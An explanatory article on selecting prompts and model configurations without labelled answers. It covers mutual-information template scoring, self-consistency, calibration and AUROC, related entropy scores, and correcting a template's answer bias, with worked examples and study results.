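# Choosing prompts and model settings without labelled answers

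## The problem of choosing without labels

A language model's accuracy on a task depends on the model, the prompt and the settings. A prompt usually comes from filling in a prompt template, which is fixed text with a slot for each input. It may also contain worked examples. The settings include the temperature, which controls how much the model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, and the number of attempts. Together, the model and these choices make up a configuration. People usually choose a configuration by trying several on questions with known answers, called labels or reference answers, and keeping the one that scores best. Label-free selection means trying to choose a configuration using only the inputs and the models' outputs. People use it when labels cost too much or, in harder cases, when nobody has the answers.

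Sorensen, Robinson and colleagues (2022), in *An Information-theoretic Approach to Prompt Engineering Without Ground Truth Labels*, wrote 20 templates that ask a model whether a film review is positive or negative, and tested each on 500 reviews from IMDB. All the templates are sensible; some present the review as part of a conversation, and others ask a plain question and leave the last word for the model to fill in. The best template reached an accuracy of 0.944 and the worst 0.450, which is below what guessing would give, and three more also fell below 0.5. One template that asks whether the sentiment is "negative or positive" scored 0.852, but swapping the two adjectives lowered its score to 0.628. Anyone with labels for the 500 reviews can find the good templates at once, but without labels there are only the model's "positive" and "negative" answers to compare.

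The models in that study are old by now, but wording still matters for small models. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, moved the task instruction away from the text that five open models had to classify. Accuracy fell in all ten combinations of model and single-sentence benchmark, by between 0.061 and 0.471; Llama-3.2-3B went from 0.747 to 0.276 at sorting news by topic. The same move changed little on two reasoning benchmarks. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that frontier models stay at 97–99% on the American law school admission test whether they receive no prompt, an expert persona or a strict answer format, which leaves little room for wording to make a difference.

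Some of the reported sensitivity also comes from how answers are scored. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemma-2 on science questions under 12 templates. With a rigid scoring rule, accuracy ranged from 0.25 to 0.90, with a standard deviation of 0.28. When a second language model compared each answer with the reference answer, the standard deviation fell to 0.005. This is a strong correction to the older literature, but this scoring method can't be used without labelled answers.

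Differences between prompts remain on items that current models find hard. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), models graded ambiguous cases under a base prompt, a short in-context version and a long one. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 62.8%, 67.0% and 71.3% respectively, and GPT-5.5 scored 59.6%, 63.8% and 67.0%, but DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 76.6%, 75.5% and 66.0%. The counts behind these figures are small (Haiku made 35, 31 and 27 errors), so no single gap is strong evidence. Still, the long prompt was the best of the three for two models and the worst for another, which is a reason not to assume that a template that works for one model will work for the next.

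### What the outputs offer

When a model classifies a film review, it gives "positive" and "negative" a probability each. These two numbers, rescaled to sum to one, are its answer distribution for that review. Entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, measures how spread out the distribution is, in bits. A 50–50 split has an entropy of 1 bit, a 90–10 split has about 0.47, and a distribution with all the probability on one answer has 0. Mutual information, a related quantity, measures how much knowing the input reduces uncertainty about the model's answer.

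When probabilities are not available, one can ask a model the same question several times. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) had models reason in steps, sampled many outputs per question and took the most common final answer, ignoring the reasoning. If ten samples end in 18 seven times, in 26 twice and in 14 once, the procedure returns 18. Self-consistency refers both to this vote and to the share of samples that give the winning answer, here 0.7. The vote needs no labels, and with 40 samples per question it raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, a Google model, on grade-school mathematics problems from 56.5% to 74.4%. The method relies on the hypothesis that correct lines of reasoning, even when they differ, agree on a final answer more often than faulty ones do. Faulty ones can still agree. If all ten samples end in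 26 and the correct answer is 18, the share is 1.0 and the answer is called a self-consistent error. When two or more models get the same item wrong, it is called a shared error.

A majority answer can also serve as a pseudo-label, replacing the missing label when scoring other outputs. Another substitute is a model judge, a language model that grades or compares the outputs.

A confidence signal is a number computed from a model's own outputs and used as a sign that an answer is right. Examples are entropy, the top probability, the self-consistency share and a percentage that the model states in words. Two properties of a signal matter. The first is calibration, which is how closely confidence matches the share of answers that are right. If a model attaches 80% confidence to 100 answers and 80 of them are right, it is calibrated at that level; if 55 are right, it is overconfident by 25 points.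 The second is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a random correct answer has a higher signal than a random wrong one. Suppose three right answers have confidence 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong ones have 0.7 and 0.5. The right answer has the higher confidence in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.83. A signal that ranks answers no better than chance has an AUROC of 0.5. The two properties are independent, because AUROC depends only on the order of the answers, so halving every confidence in a calibrated signal would ruin its calibration without changing its AUROC.

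### Ranking configurations, ranking answers, estimating accuracy

A confidence signal might do three jobs, which are easy to confuse. It might rank configurations, to find which template or model is right most often. It might rank a single configuration's answers by reliability, so that a person can check the doubtful ones. Or it might estimate how often a configuration is right, such as 60% or 90% of the time. *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* (2021) poses the last two as separate problems and treats finding the individual errors as the harder one.

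An invented example with two configurations and five items shows how far apart the jobs can lie.

| Item | Confidence of A | A's answer | Confidence of B | B's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | right | 0.90 | wrong |
| 2 | 0.98 | right | 0.85 | right |
| 3 | 0.97 | wrong | 0.80 | right |
| 4 | 0.96 | wrong | 0.75 | right |
| 5 | 0.95 | wrong | 0.70 | right |
| Mean confidence, accuracy | 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
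| AUROC | 1.0 | | 0.0 | |

Within A, confidence ranks the answers perfectly, since both right answers have higher confidence than all three wrong ones. But A's mean confidence is 0.97, while its accuracy is only 0.40. Within B, mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.80, but the single wrong answer has the highest confidence. Choosing the configuration with the higher mean confidence therefore selects A, which is right half as often as B. If 0.30 is subtracted from each of A's confidences, A's mean falls to 0.67 and the comparison correctly favours B. A's AUROC is still 1.0, and its mean confidence is still 27 points above its accuracy.

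Real models have produced results like those in column A. In *One Score, Two Decisions*, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) had models diagnose patients from lists of clinical findings. On the rarest diseases, the models' stated confidence was far too high, yet Qwen-32B's confidence still separated right from wrong diagnoses with an AUROC of 0.90. On MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice benchmark, Karmakar and Chatterjee found five models with accuracies between 16% and 29% whose average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points higher than their accuracy.

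Ranking answers by confidence also has a limit, because it cannot add correct answers. Jiang and colleagues use this limit as a preliminary check. If a configuration is right on a fraction p of cases and only its most confident fraction c is kept, accuracy among the kept cases cannot exceed p/c (or 1, if p/c is larger). The eight small models in their main comparison put the correct ultra-rare disease first in at most 4.6% of cases, so keeping a tenth of the cases would give at most 46% accuracy, even with a perfect confidence signal.

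*How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (Kuboyama, 2026) gives a two-item example in which two classifiers can be compared on accuracy without labels, but not on how well their confidence orders the items. The classifiers make identical predictions, so their accuracy is the same whatever the true labels are. But they rank the two items in opposite orders of confidence. If exactly one prediction is wrong, the better ordering belongs to the classifier that is less confident in that prediction than in the correct one, and identifying that classifier requires the labels.

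### Baselines and the usual score

Two baselines bracket any method for ranking configurations. Random choice among the candidates gives, on average, their mean accuracy. The oracle choice is the candidate that the labels show to be best, and no method that picks a single candidate can beat it. The usual score is the share of the gap between them that a method recovers:

(accuracy of the chosen candidate − mean accuracy) / (best accuracy − mean accuracy)

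The 20 film-review templates have a mean accuracy of 0.771, and the best has an accuracy of 0.944. A method that picked the second-best, at 0.920, would score (0.920 − 0.771) / (0.944 − 0.771), or about 0.86. A method that picked the worst would score about −1.9, because the score is negative for any template less accurate than the mean.

*Improving Probability-based Prompt Selection Through Unified Evaluation and Analysis* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) instead divides the chosen prompt's F1 score by the oracle's. F1 combines the share of a classifier's positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives that it finds. Such a ratio makes weak methods look better than they are. Computed on accuracy for the film reviews, it is 0.97 for the second-best template and 0.82 for random choice, which has a gap score of 0. Percentages on the two scales are therefore not directly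 comparable.

Neither score measures whether the candidates were good. On a word-meaning task where guessing gets 50%, the best of the 20 templates that Sorensen and colleagues wrote reached 54%. A method could recover the whole gap on that task and still choose a template too inaccurate to use.

### Why outputs alone cannot rank two configurations

Suppose two configurations have answered the same n items, and we have all their outputs, including answers, probabilities and repeated samples. Their answers differ on d items. Only these items can affect the difference in accuracy, because wherever the answers match, both are right or both are wrong. The first configuration could be right on all d items and lead by d/n, or the second could be right on all of them and lead by the same amount. The outputs are identical in both cases, so any rule that uses only the outputs must pick the same winner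 in both and be wrong in one. With 500 items and 60 disagreements, the true difference could be anything from 12 percentage points in favour of the first to 12 in favour of the second. Adding more candidates does not help, because the correct answers could match those of any one candidate, which would then score 100%.

In practice, when two prompts produce different answers, each can be right on some of the questions. Satla and Nagaraj (2026), in *Labels, Sources and Routes*, put 50 questions to GPT-4o before and after changing the labels on the answer options. The model got 39 right each time, but 11 answers changed. Five went from right to wrong, five from wrong to right, and one from a wrong answer to a different wrong answer. Without the correct answers, a researcher could count the changes but could not tell that the gains and losses were equal.

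Items on which two classifiers agree do not affect the difference in their accuracy, but they can affect the difference in other measures, such as F1. In *When Disagreement Labels Do Not Identify F1 Rankings*, Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues (2026) construct an example with ten items, in which two classifiers disagree on three. Labels for those three are enough to establish that the second classifier gets one more item right than the first. But the first classifier's F1 score can be higher (1/5 against 0) or lower (4/5 against 6/7) than the second's, depending on where the positive cases fall among the seven items on which they agree.

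The argument gives every possible set of correct answers the same standing, even one that always agrees with the worse-looking configuration. Such a set may be extremely improbable, which is why label-free methods can work at all. But judging it improbable requires some knowledge of how outputs relate to the truth, which the outputs themselves cannot provide. That knowledge can come from understanding the task or from experience with similar models on labelled questions.

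Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove a related result about estimating accuracy. Given a classifier, labelled data from one source and unlabelled data from another, no method can work in general without restrictions on how the two sources differ. Every method therefore rests on "(perhaps unstated) assumptions". Their own method sets a confidence threshold so that the share of labelled items above it equals the classifier's accuracy on those items. It then uses the share of new items above the same threshold as its estimate of accuracy on the new data. This assumes that the share above the threshold still matches accuracy when the data change.

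So every label-free method adds a premise, sometimes explicitly, and that premise is the first thing to look for. In *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014) recover the accuracies of several yes-or-no classifiers from their predictions alone by assuming that the classifiers err independently. In *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017) assume that classifiers which agree are more likely to be right, and add logical constraints (an item cannot belong to two mutually exclusive classes). Their estimates come within a few percent of the true accuracies on four datasets. Sorensen and colleagues argue that if a model is calibrated, meaning its confidence matches its accuracy, a template that elicits confident answers should also elicit correct ones.

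*LLMs Judging LLMs* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) examines what one has to assume to rank candidates with a model judge. When the judge marks answers as good or bad, and there are enough answers to rule out chance, its marks determine the true ranking if it errs at the same rates for every candidate and does better than random. Without the assumption that it does better than random, the same marks fit both the true ranking and its exact reverse. With three or more grades, the ranking can stay undetermined even when both conditions hold.

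## Scoring prompts by how informative their predictions are

A template that makes a model answer "positive" to every film review is useless, and so is one that leaves the model at 50–50 on every review. Sorensen and colleagues check for both failures without labels by using the model's probabilities to estimate the mutual information between the input and the model's answer. They pick the template with the highest value.

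### From template to score

People first write a set of templates that are as varied as possible. Sorensen and colleagues wrote some as test questions, some as conversations between friends and some as Python code. They then tried each template on a few inputs, without using labels, and looked at the model's most probable next words. On a yes-or-no reading task, a usable template leads the model to put most of the probability on words like "Yes" and "No". If the most probable next word is "I" or a line break, the template needs rewriting or replacing.

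The next step is to run every template on a sample of inputs, which can be the same inputs that need answers. For each prompt, the model gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A collapsing step turns these probabilities into an answer distribution. It adds up the probabilities of all tokens that stand for the same answer, drops the other tokens, and rescales the sums to add up to one. For example, "Yes", "yes", "YES" and the fragment "ye" all count towards yes. If the yes tokens total 0.45, the no tokens 0.15 and everything else 0.40, the answer distribution is 0.75 for yes and 0.25 for no.

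With N inputs x₁ to x_N, the score of a template t is

score(t) = H( (1/N) Σ p(y | xᵢ, t) ) − (1/N) Σ H( p(y | xᵢ, t) )

The first term is the entropy of the average answer distribution over all inputs. It is large when the template produces a mix of answers across the dataset. The second term is the average of the entropies for the individual inputs. It is small when the model is confident on each input. A high score therefore requires the model to be confident on each input and to give answers that vary across inputs.

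Suppose there are two reviews, the first positive and the second negative, and the first number in each pair is the probability of "positive".

| Predictions for the two reviews | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Score (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | 1.000 | 0.469 | 0.531 |
| (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) | 1.000 | 0.971 | 0.029 |
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.1) | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0 |
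| (0.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.1) | 1.000 | 0.469 | 0.531 |

The template in the first row gets both reviews right with confidence. The second row's template barely gets both right, and its score is close to zero. In the third row, the model gives the same prediction whatever the review. The last row swaps the answers of the first, so both are wrong, but the score is still 0.531 bits because entropy depends on the probabilities and not on which answer they belong to. On any task with two answers, swapping the answers of a template with 90% accuracy gives a template with 10% accuracy and the same score.

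Bad answers can score high even when they aren't swapped. Suppose half the reviews are long, and a template leads the model to call every long review positive and every short one negative, with full confidence. The template would score the maximum of 1 bit, but its accuracy would be about 50% if length had nothing to do with sentiment. Using the score to choose templates therefore assumes that when the model's answers depend strongly on the input, they depend on it in the way the task requires. This is plausible for sensible templates and a task the model can do, but much less plausible for a task it can't do.

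### Results on GPT-3 and older models

Sorensen and colleagues tested the score on eight datasets, with 20 templates and 500 items for each. Three have open answers (one word from a passage, or a missing word in a text), and the other five have two to five options. The eight models ranged from the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, to GPT-3, with 175 billion.

On the largest model, the chosen template was more accurate than both the mean and the median template on all eight datasets, and it was the best of the 20 on three of them. On average, the method recovered 90% of the gap between mean and best accuracy. It can rank the top templates in slightly the wrong order. On SQuAD, a reading task, the most accurate template got 82.0% right and scored 4.950, while the second most accurate got 80.0% right and scored slightly higher, at 4.965.

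The method worked less well with smaller models, and it did poorly across model sizes on two datasets: COPA, which asks which of two alternatives is more plausible, and WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. On the other six datasets, the top-scoring template was better than average in 83% of the combinations of model and dataset, and in all of them for the two largest models. On COPA and WiC, nearly every template had an accuracy close to the 50% expected from guessing. Only the largest model on COPA did clearly better, with 78.2% for its best template. Even then, accuracy would have dropped a lot without the top-scoring template, whereas on the other six datasets the next few templates were also good. Sorensen and colleagues warn against using the method without some idea of how high a score must be for acceptable accuracy on a given kind of task.

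They also compared mutual information with accuracy on a few labelled items. In 100 random splits of each dataset, they used between 2 and 256 items to choose a template, once by accuracy and once by mutual information, without the labels. With very few items, mutual information chose the better template on average. One likely reason is that accuracy on two items can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so many of the 20 templates tie, while mutual information also uses the size of the probabilities. As the number of items grew, accuracy often chose the better template. Mutual information is also risky with only two items, because if both happen to be positive reviews, a perfectly accurate and fully confident template scores 0.

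Combining the five highest-scoring templates can protect against one that scores well but is inaccurate. Sorensen and colleagues compared this combination with every other group of five and with all 20 together. It matched or beat the full set on all but one dataset, with a quarter of the computation by their count. But ranking the templates already means running all 20 on the sample, so the combination saves computation only on items outside it. Combining all the prompts may also be a good choice. *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025) compared 58 prompts that ask models for a numerical score. On most of the recent models tested, the average over all 58 agreed better with the gold standard than any single prompt did. Averaging them all requires no selection, but it takes 58 runs per item.

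Templates chosen with one model also tended to work with others. Sorensen and colleagues chose templates with each of the eight models and tested them on all eight. The chosen templates did worse than the average template in only one of the 64 combinations. Results were most reliable when a large model was used either to choose the templates or to answer. Someone could therefore choose a template using a model that exposes its probabilities and use it on one that does not, although this evidence covers only models of the GPT-2 and GPT-3 generation.

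### Why high mutual information might mean high accuracy

Sorensen and colleagues give two theoretical reasons to expect the score to work. One is that a calibrated model should be right more often when a template makes it more confident. Earlier studies had found that large networks are calibrated after about one pass through their training data and lose that calibration when they overfit. GPT-3 had made about 1.57 passes on average, so Sorensen and colleagues had "reason to believe" that it was fairly well calibrated.

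A calibrated model can't put 0.9 on the wrong answer every time, so calibration would rule out the swapped template, provided the model is calibrated under each template separately. Good average calibration on ordinary text doesn't guarantee this, and one would expect calibration to fail under a template that misleads the model. In related work on detecting errors, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that low entropy is an especially poor guide to correctness on TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions that models repeat with confidence.

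Maximising mutual information can favour the less accurate template even when calibration is perfect. For example, on a balanced two-answer task, one calibrated template might give its top answer a probability of 0.89 on every item, so it is right 89% of the time. Another might give 1.0 on half the items and 0.7 on the other half, so it is right 85% of the time. If both produce the two answers equally often, the first scores 0.50 bits and the second 0.56. The second scores higher because entropy falls more when the top probability goes from 0.9 to 1.0 than it rises when the probability goes from 0.8 to 0.7. Under perfect calibration, the average top probability would be the better score, because it equals the accuracy.

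The other justification is the data processing inequality, the theorem that processing data cannot add information. If f(X) is the prompt made from input X, then I(f(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y), where I stands for mutual information. Sorensen and colleagues conclude that the highest-scoring template comes closest to the limit I(X; Y) and so preserves the most information between X and Y. But in their score, Y is the model's own answer, and its distribution changes from one template to the next, so the templates do not share a limit. The two sides are also equal for any template that includes the whole input, because such a template loses no information about X. If Y were the true answer, the templates would share a limit, but all those that include the whole input would reach it and therefore tie.

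The same theorem does support a weaker conclusion, that the score is an upper limit on how much information the model's answers carry about the correct label. The model receives the input X but not the label L, so its answer Y can be related to the label only through the input, and therefore I(L; Y) ≤ I(X; Y). A low score thus counts against a template, but a high score does not show that the template is accurate. The swapped template scores high because its answers are informative about the label, even though they are wrong, and anyone who knew about the swap could reverse every answer and be right.

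A template can score near zero and still be accurate in use, because the limit applies to answers drawn at random according to the model's probabilities. In the second row of the worked example, the predictions are (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6). Answers drawn at random would be wrong 40% of the time, but taking the more probable answer gets both reviews right.

*Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) interprets the method differently, as a way to reduce the part of a model's uncertainty that comes from confusing templates. This interpretation fits the results on GPT-3, but it gives no reason to expect that reducing this uncertainty also makes the model more accurate.

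### Global entropy, local entropy and other relatives

Yang and colleagues compared mutual information with several other label-free scores under the same conditions. They used 13 datasets, 100 prompts for each dataset, and ten models with 1.3 to 66 billion parameters. GPT-3.5 wrote most of the prompts, and two of the researchers checked and corrected them. They give detailed results only for OPT 2.7B, but the overall pattern was similar for the other models.

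Different groups proposed these scores for different purposes, including ordering worked examples. Yang and colleagues show that most of the scores correspond roughly to one part of the mutual information formula.

| Score | Prompt it selects | Relation to mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Global entropy | The one whose top answers are spread most evenly over the options | First term, with all probability moved to the top answer |
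| Local entropy | The one with the highest average entropy | Second term, with the opposite sign |
| Minimum description length | For each item, the one with the lowest entropy | Second term, one item at a time |
| Perplexity | The one whose filled-in text is most probable under the model | Concerns the text of the prompt, not the answer |

They also tested zero-label prompt selection, which ranks prompts by their agreement with the combined answers of all the prompts.

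Local entropy and perplexity did worst. On average over the datasets, both selected prompts that were worse than the average prompt, so choosing at random would have done better. Local entropy failed because it selects the prompt on which the model is least confident (see the table). In the worked example, it would prefer the predictions (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) to (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9).

Perplexity measures how predictable a text is for the model, and is lower for more predictable text. Natural, familiar wording may well make a prompt easier for a model to handle, but the prompt's perplexity doesn't depend on which answer the model gives. Yang and colleagues suggest that their varied prompt formats also put the method at a disadvantage, because its inventors had always placed the input at the start. Results on more recent models also suggest that perplexity is a weak guide to accuracy,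 although they compare questions, not templates. *LPDS* (2026) reports an AUROC of only 0.50 to 0.54 when input perplexity was used to predict whether instruction-tuned models would answer correctly on three sets of calculation problems. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025), the rank correlation between Qwen2.5-Math-7B's entropy on the text of a maths question and its accuracy on that question was about 0.07.

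Global entropy did better than one might expect, given that it ignores the model's confidence. It measures how evenly the model's top answers are spread. This equals the mutual information between the input and the top answer, because the input determines the top answer and the conditional entropy is therefore zero. Its weakness is that random answers spread just as evenly as correct ones. It is still useful for checking whether a model has collapsed into giving the same answer every time. *JudgeSense* (2026) measures how consistently model judges decide when the wording of their instructions changes. A judge that always said yes would look perfectly consistent, so the study also computed the entropy of 25 judges' decisions on each task. The lowest value was 0.881 bits, compared with 0 for a judge that always gives the same verdict.

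No score was best on all 13 datasets. Where the labels were balanced, global entropy and minimum description length came first, with mutual information close behind. Where they were unbalanced, mutual information did best. Global entropy does worse there because it favours prompts that spread answers evenly across the labels, even when the correct answers are uneven.

Mutual information has the same bias in a weaker form. Suppose 90% of reviews are positive. A perfect, fully confident template gives "positive" on 90% of them and scores 0.469 bits. A fully confident template that gives each answer half the time scores 1 bit, although it can be right on at most 60% of the reviews. Mutual information includes a confidence term that global entropy lacks, but this helps only if the better template is also more confident. Yang and colleagues left out datasets on which always giving the most common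 label could do well, so their main results provide little evidence about cases this extreme. In further analysis, they found that both scores had limitations when the labels were extremely unbalanced.

Mutual information did less well on a third group of datasets, where the options are whole sentences that differ from item to item. One reason was that the method used only the probability of an option's first token, and two long options can begin the same way or differ mostly at the end. Using a value computed from all of an option's tokens improved the selection in almost every test.

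Yang and colleagues then combined the most successful parts into a variant that uses all tokens, takes global entropy as its first term and, like minimum description length, can choose a different prompt for each item. The prompts it selected achieved 94.98% of the best single prompt's F1, compared with 87.79% for global entropy, the best existing method on average. The gain may be slightly overstated, because the researchers compared several variants on the same 13 datasets that supplied the final figure, which favours the top scorer. Methods that choose a prompt for each item were also unstable, and their results varied considerably when the researchers repeated the selection with random sets of 50 prompts. Such methods can also go badly wrong if one prompt makes the model give the same answer to everything with great confidence, because they will then choose that prompt for most items.

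### Correcting a template's bias towards one answer

A template can lean towards one answer whatever the input. If the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.9 for one review and 0.6 for another, it answers "positive" both times, but the drop from 0.9 to 0.6 may still reflect a real difference between the reviews. To recover that difference, one can compare the probability of an answer given the input, p(y | x, t), with the probability of the same answer under the template in general, p(y | t). The logarithm of their ratio is the pointwise mutual information of the input and the answer:

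PMI(x, y) = log [ p(y | x, t) / p(y | t) ]

The difficult part is estimating p(y | t). Contextual calibration, an earlier method, fills the slot with content-free text ("N/A", "[MASK]" and an empty string) and averages the results. Domain-conditional PMI uses one piece of text that indicates the kind of task but contains no item. Yang and colleagues' version leaves the slot empty, because choosing suitable text by hand for 1,300 prompts was too much work.

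Yang and colleagues applied each correction to the answers, to the selection of prompts, and to both. In all three cases, the selected prompts did worse than without any correction. Contextual calibration lowered the F1 of more than half the prompts on seven of the 13 datasets. The researchers attribute this to the estimate of p(y | t), which one method bases on three artificial inputs and the other on just one. A model's response to "N/A" in place of a film review may have little to do with which answers it generally favours for film reviews. The comparison isn't entirely fair to the older methods, because contextual calibration was mainly meant for prompts with worked examples and domain-conditional PMI for a hand-picked text.

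Their own method, calibration by marginalization, estimates the leaning from the real inputs. By the law of total probability,

p(y | t) = Σₓ p(y | x, t) p(x | t)

If each of the N inputs counts equally, then p(x | t) = 1/N, and the corrected value of an answer is

q(y | x, t) = p(y | x, t) / [ (1/N) Σₓ′ p(y | x′, t) ]

The denominator is the average answer distribution already computed for the first term of the mutual information score, so the correction needs no further runs of the model. For the two reviews above, the predictions are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4), and their average is (0.75, 0.25). Dividing gives (1.2, 0.4) for the first review and (0.8, 1.6) for the second. The first answer stays "positive", and the second changes from "positive" to "negative".

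The correction helps if the second review is negative, but if both reviews are positive, it changes a right answer to a wrong one. Like the first term of the score, the correction favours a mix of answers, so it is risky on inputs that mostly share one label.

The correction improved more than half of the prompts on each of the 13 datasets, and nearly all of them on seven. When it was applied to both the answers and the selection, and combined with the all-token version of mutual information, the selected prompts reached 96.85% of the F1 of the best prompt with corrected answers. The same result is 99.44% of the F1 of the best prompt without correction, but only because that F1 is lower. This combination also varied least when the set of prompts changed. Correcting the selection but not the answers made every method worse, which makes sense because the score is then based on answers that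 won't be used.

### Evidence from instruction-tuned and reasoning models

These experiments used models that continue a text, most of them from before 2023. Current assistants have had further training to follow instructions, and many reason at length before they answer. A search for studies from 2025 and 2026 found none that ranks templates by Sorensen and colleagues' score on such models and checks the ranking against labels. The 90% result should therefore not be assumed to hold for current assistants.

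Prompt construction still matters for newer models, so the missing test would still be useful. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) varied the order of the worked examples in prompts for GPT-5 and open models with up to 27 billion parameters. Changing the order affected performance about as much as replacing the examples. They found near-best orders by testing on a separate development set, which requires labels.

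The closest recent evidence concerns only confidence. In *When are likely answers right?*, Zenn and Geiping (2026) measured the probability that Qwen and Olmo models gave to their own full responses, on six benchmarks and with eight decoding methods (procedures for choosing the next token). Within a single dataset and setup, more probable responses were usually more likely to be correct, especially in mathematics. But changing a method's settings so that responses became more probable lowered accuracy about as often as it raised it. Switching to a method that produced more probable responses did not reliably improve accuracy either.

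Choosing a template is a comparison between setups. If the same pattern holds for templates, a template that produces more confident predictions is not a safe choice, even on a model whose confidence helps predict which individual answers are correct. However, Zenn and Geiping did not compare templates. They also measured the probability of the whole response, including its wording, whereas the mutual information score uses only the distribution over answers. Their result weakens the calibration argument but does not show how well the full score would perform.

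*Knowing How to Edit* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the name "mutual information" for a different measure from Sorensen and colleagues' score. The study ran 11,530 prompts ten times each on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model. For each question, it subtracted the entropy of the answers with the prompt from the entropy without it. A prompt that made the model give the same answer to every question would do well on this measure, since it leaves no uncertainty on any of them. Sorensen and colleagues' score avoids this problem by including the spread of answers across inputs, which this measure omits. Chen and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict whether a prompt would be right in more than half of its ten runs. Their measure supplied 10.7% of the total feature importance, while the entropy without the prompt supplied 30.9%, which suggests that the question's difficulty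 mattered more than the prompt's effect.

Spread alone has had a small success in a different setting. Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Pass Captures the Gain of Document Assessment in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, studied systems in which a model rates retrieved documents from 0 to 5 and then answers a question from the best ones. To compare instructions for the rating step without labelled answers, they ran a pilot that collects ratings for 50 questions and computes the entropy of the scores. Low entropy means that most documents share a few scores, so the ratings can't separate them well, and the pilot recommends a different instruction. On two benchmarks outside the main comparison, it recommended the most accurate option or one nearly tied with it. Two benchmarks are limited evidence, and Lee and colleagues use the pilot only to decide which option to test first. They use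 labels to make the final choice.

Searching harder for a high score also calls for caution. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, covers methods that train models with their own confidence as the reward, and notes that optimisation can make such signals "increasingly detached from correctness". Picking from 20 handwritten templates optimises the score only a little, but generating thousands and keeping the highest-scoring one would optimise it much more, and would be more likely to select a template whose predictions are confident but wrong.

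### Hidden probabilities and long reasoning

The original method reads the answer from the first token, which suits models trained to reply in sentences poorly. Suppose the first token of a reply is "The" with probability 0.99, "Yes" with probability 0.006 and "No" with probability 0.004. The collapsing step drops "The" and returns (0.6, 0.4), a distribution based on 1% of the probability. The check on a few inputs should catch such a template, but the alternative is often no better. *My Answer is C* (2024) compared first-token probabilities with the written answers of instruction-tuned models on multiple-choice questions and found that the two often disagreed. *Look at the Text* (2024) found that the written answers were also more robust to changes in the form of the questions, except in Mistral, where the first token matched the text and both were about equally robust.

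First-token confidence can also be extreme without indicating much about the answer, because it may only reflect how the model begins a reply. In *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026), the instruction-tuned Gemma4-31B gave its most likely first token a probability of 0.995 on grade-school maths problems. Forcing it to start with another of its top 20 tokens hardly changed how often it reached the right answer. The base version of the model had a more even distribution, and its accuracy fell from 70% with the top token to 55% with the twentieth.

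Many commercial models don't provide any token probabilities. Yang and colleagues name this as a limitation of the whole family of methods. *Option-ID Based Elimination For Multiple Choice Questions* (2025), which still uses domain-conditional PMI as a baseline, tests only open models for the same reason. *PromptNCE* (2026) explores whether models can estimate the probabilities needed for pointwise mutual information when a prompt asks for them. It measures how well the estimates match values derived from human data, so it doesn't show whether they would select good templates.

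The more direct substitute is to sample several answers to each prompt and use their shares as the answer distribution. This takes more calls. Running 20 templates on 500 items takes 10,000 calls with one answer each, and 100,000 with ten. Sampling also inflates the score. A template that leaves the model at 50–50 on every input has a true score of 0. With two samples per input, the answers match half the time, and the estimated entropy for those inputs is 0 instead of 1. The average entropy is then about 0.5, and so is the score. With ten samples, the score is still about 0.08 bits, more than the 0.029 that separated a weak template from a useless one in the worked example. Giving every template the same number of samples doesn't fully remove the problem, because the inflation is larger for uncertain templates than for confident ones.

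With a single answer per input, each estimated distribution has zero entropy, so the score becomes the entropy of the answers across the dataset and measures only how spread out they are.

Long reasoning adds a further complication even when probabilities are available. By the time a model writes its final answer, the reasoning above it has usually settled what that answer will be. Suppose that six of ten attempts at a problem end in 18 and four in 26, each with a probability of 0.99 on the answer given. Within any one attempt, the entropy is about 0.08 bits. Across the ten, it is 0.97. The answer distribution that the score requires is the one across attempts:

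p(y | x, t) = Σᵣ p(r | x, t) p(y | r, x, t)

where r runs over the possible lines of reasoning. Nobody can list them all, so sampling is necessary here too.

On problems with open answers, even a perfect estimate of this distribution may be useless for ranking templates. Suppose no two of N questions share a possible answer, as is nearly the case for a varied set of maths problems. The entropy of the average distribution is then log₂ N plus the average entropy. Subtracting the average entropy leaves log₂ N for every template, however confident its predictions are. For 500 questions, that is 8.97 bits. Calibration by marginalization fails on the same questions because the corrected value of every possible answer is N. This problem did not arise on Sorensen and colleagues' open-answer datasets because they scored first tokens, and uncertain predictions tend to spread probability over the same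 common words on many items. It does not arise on multiple-choice questions either, since all items share the same few letters. But when the correct letters are in random order, an even average distribution over A, B, C and D shows only that the template does not favour one position.

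## Using agreement among candidates in place of labels

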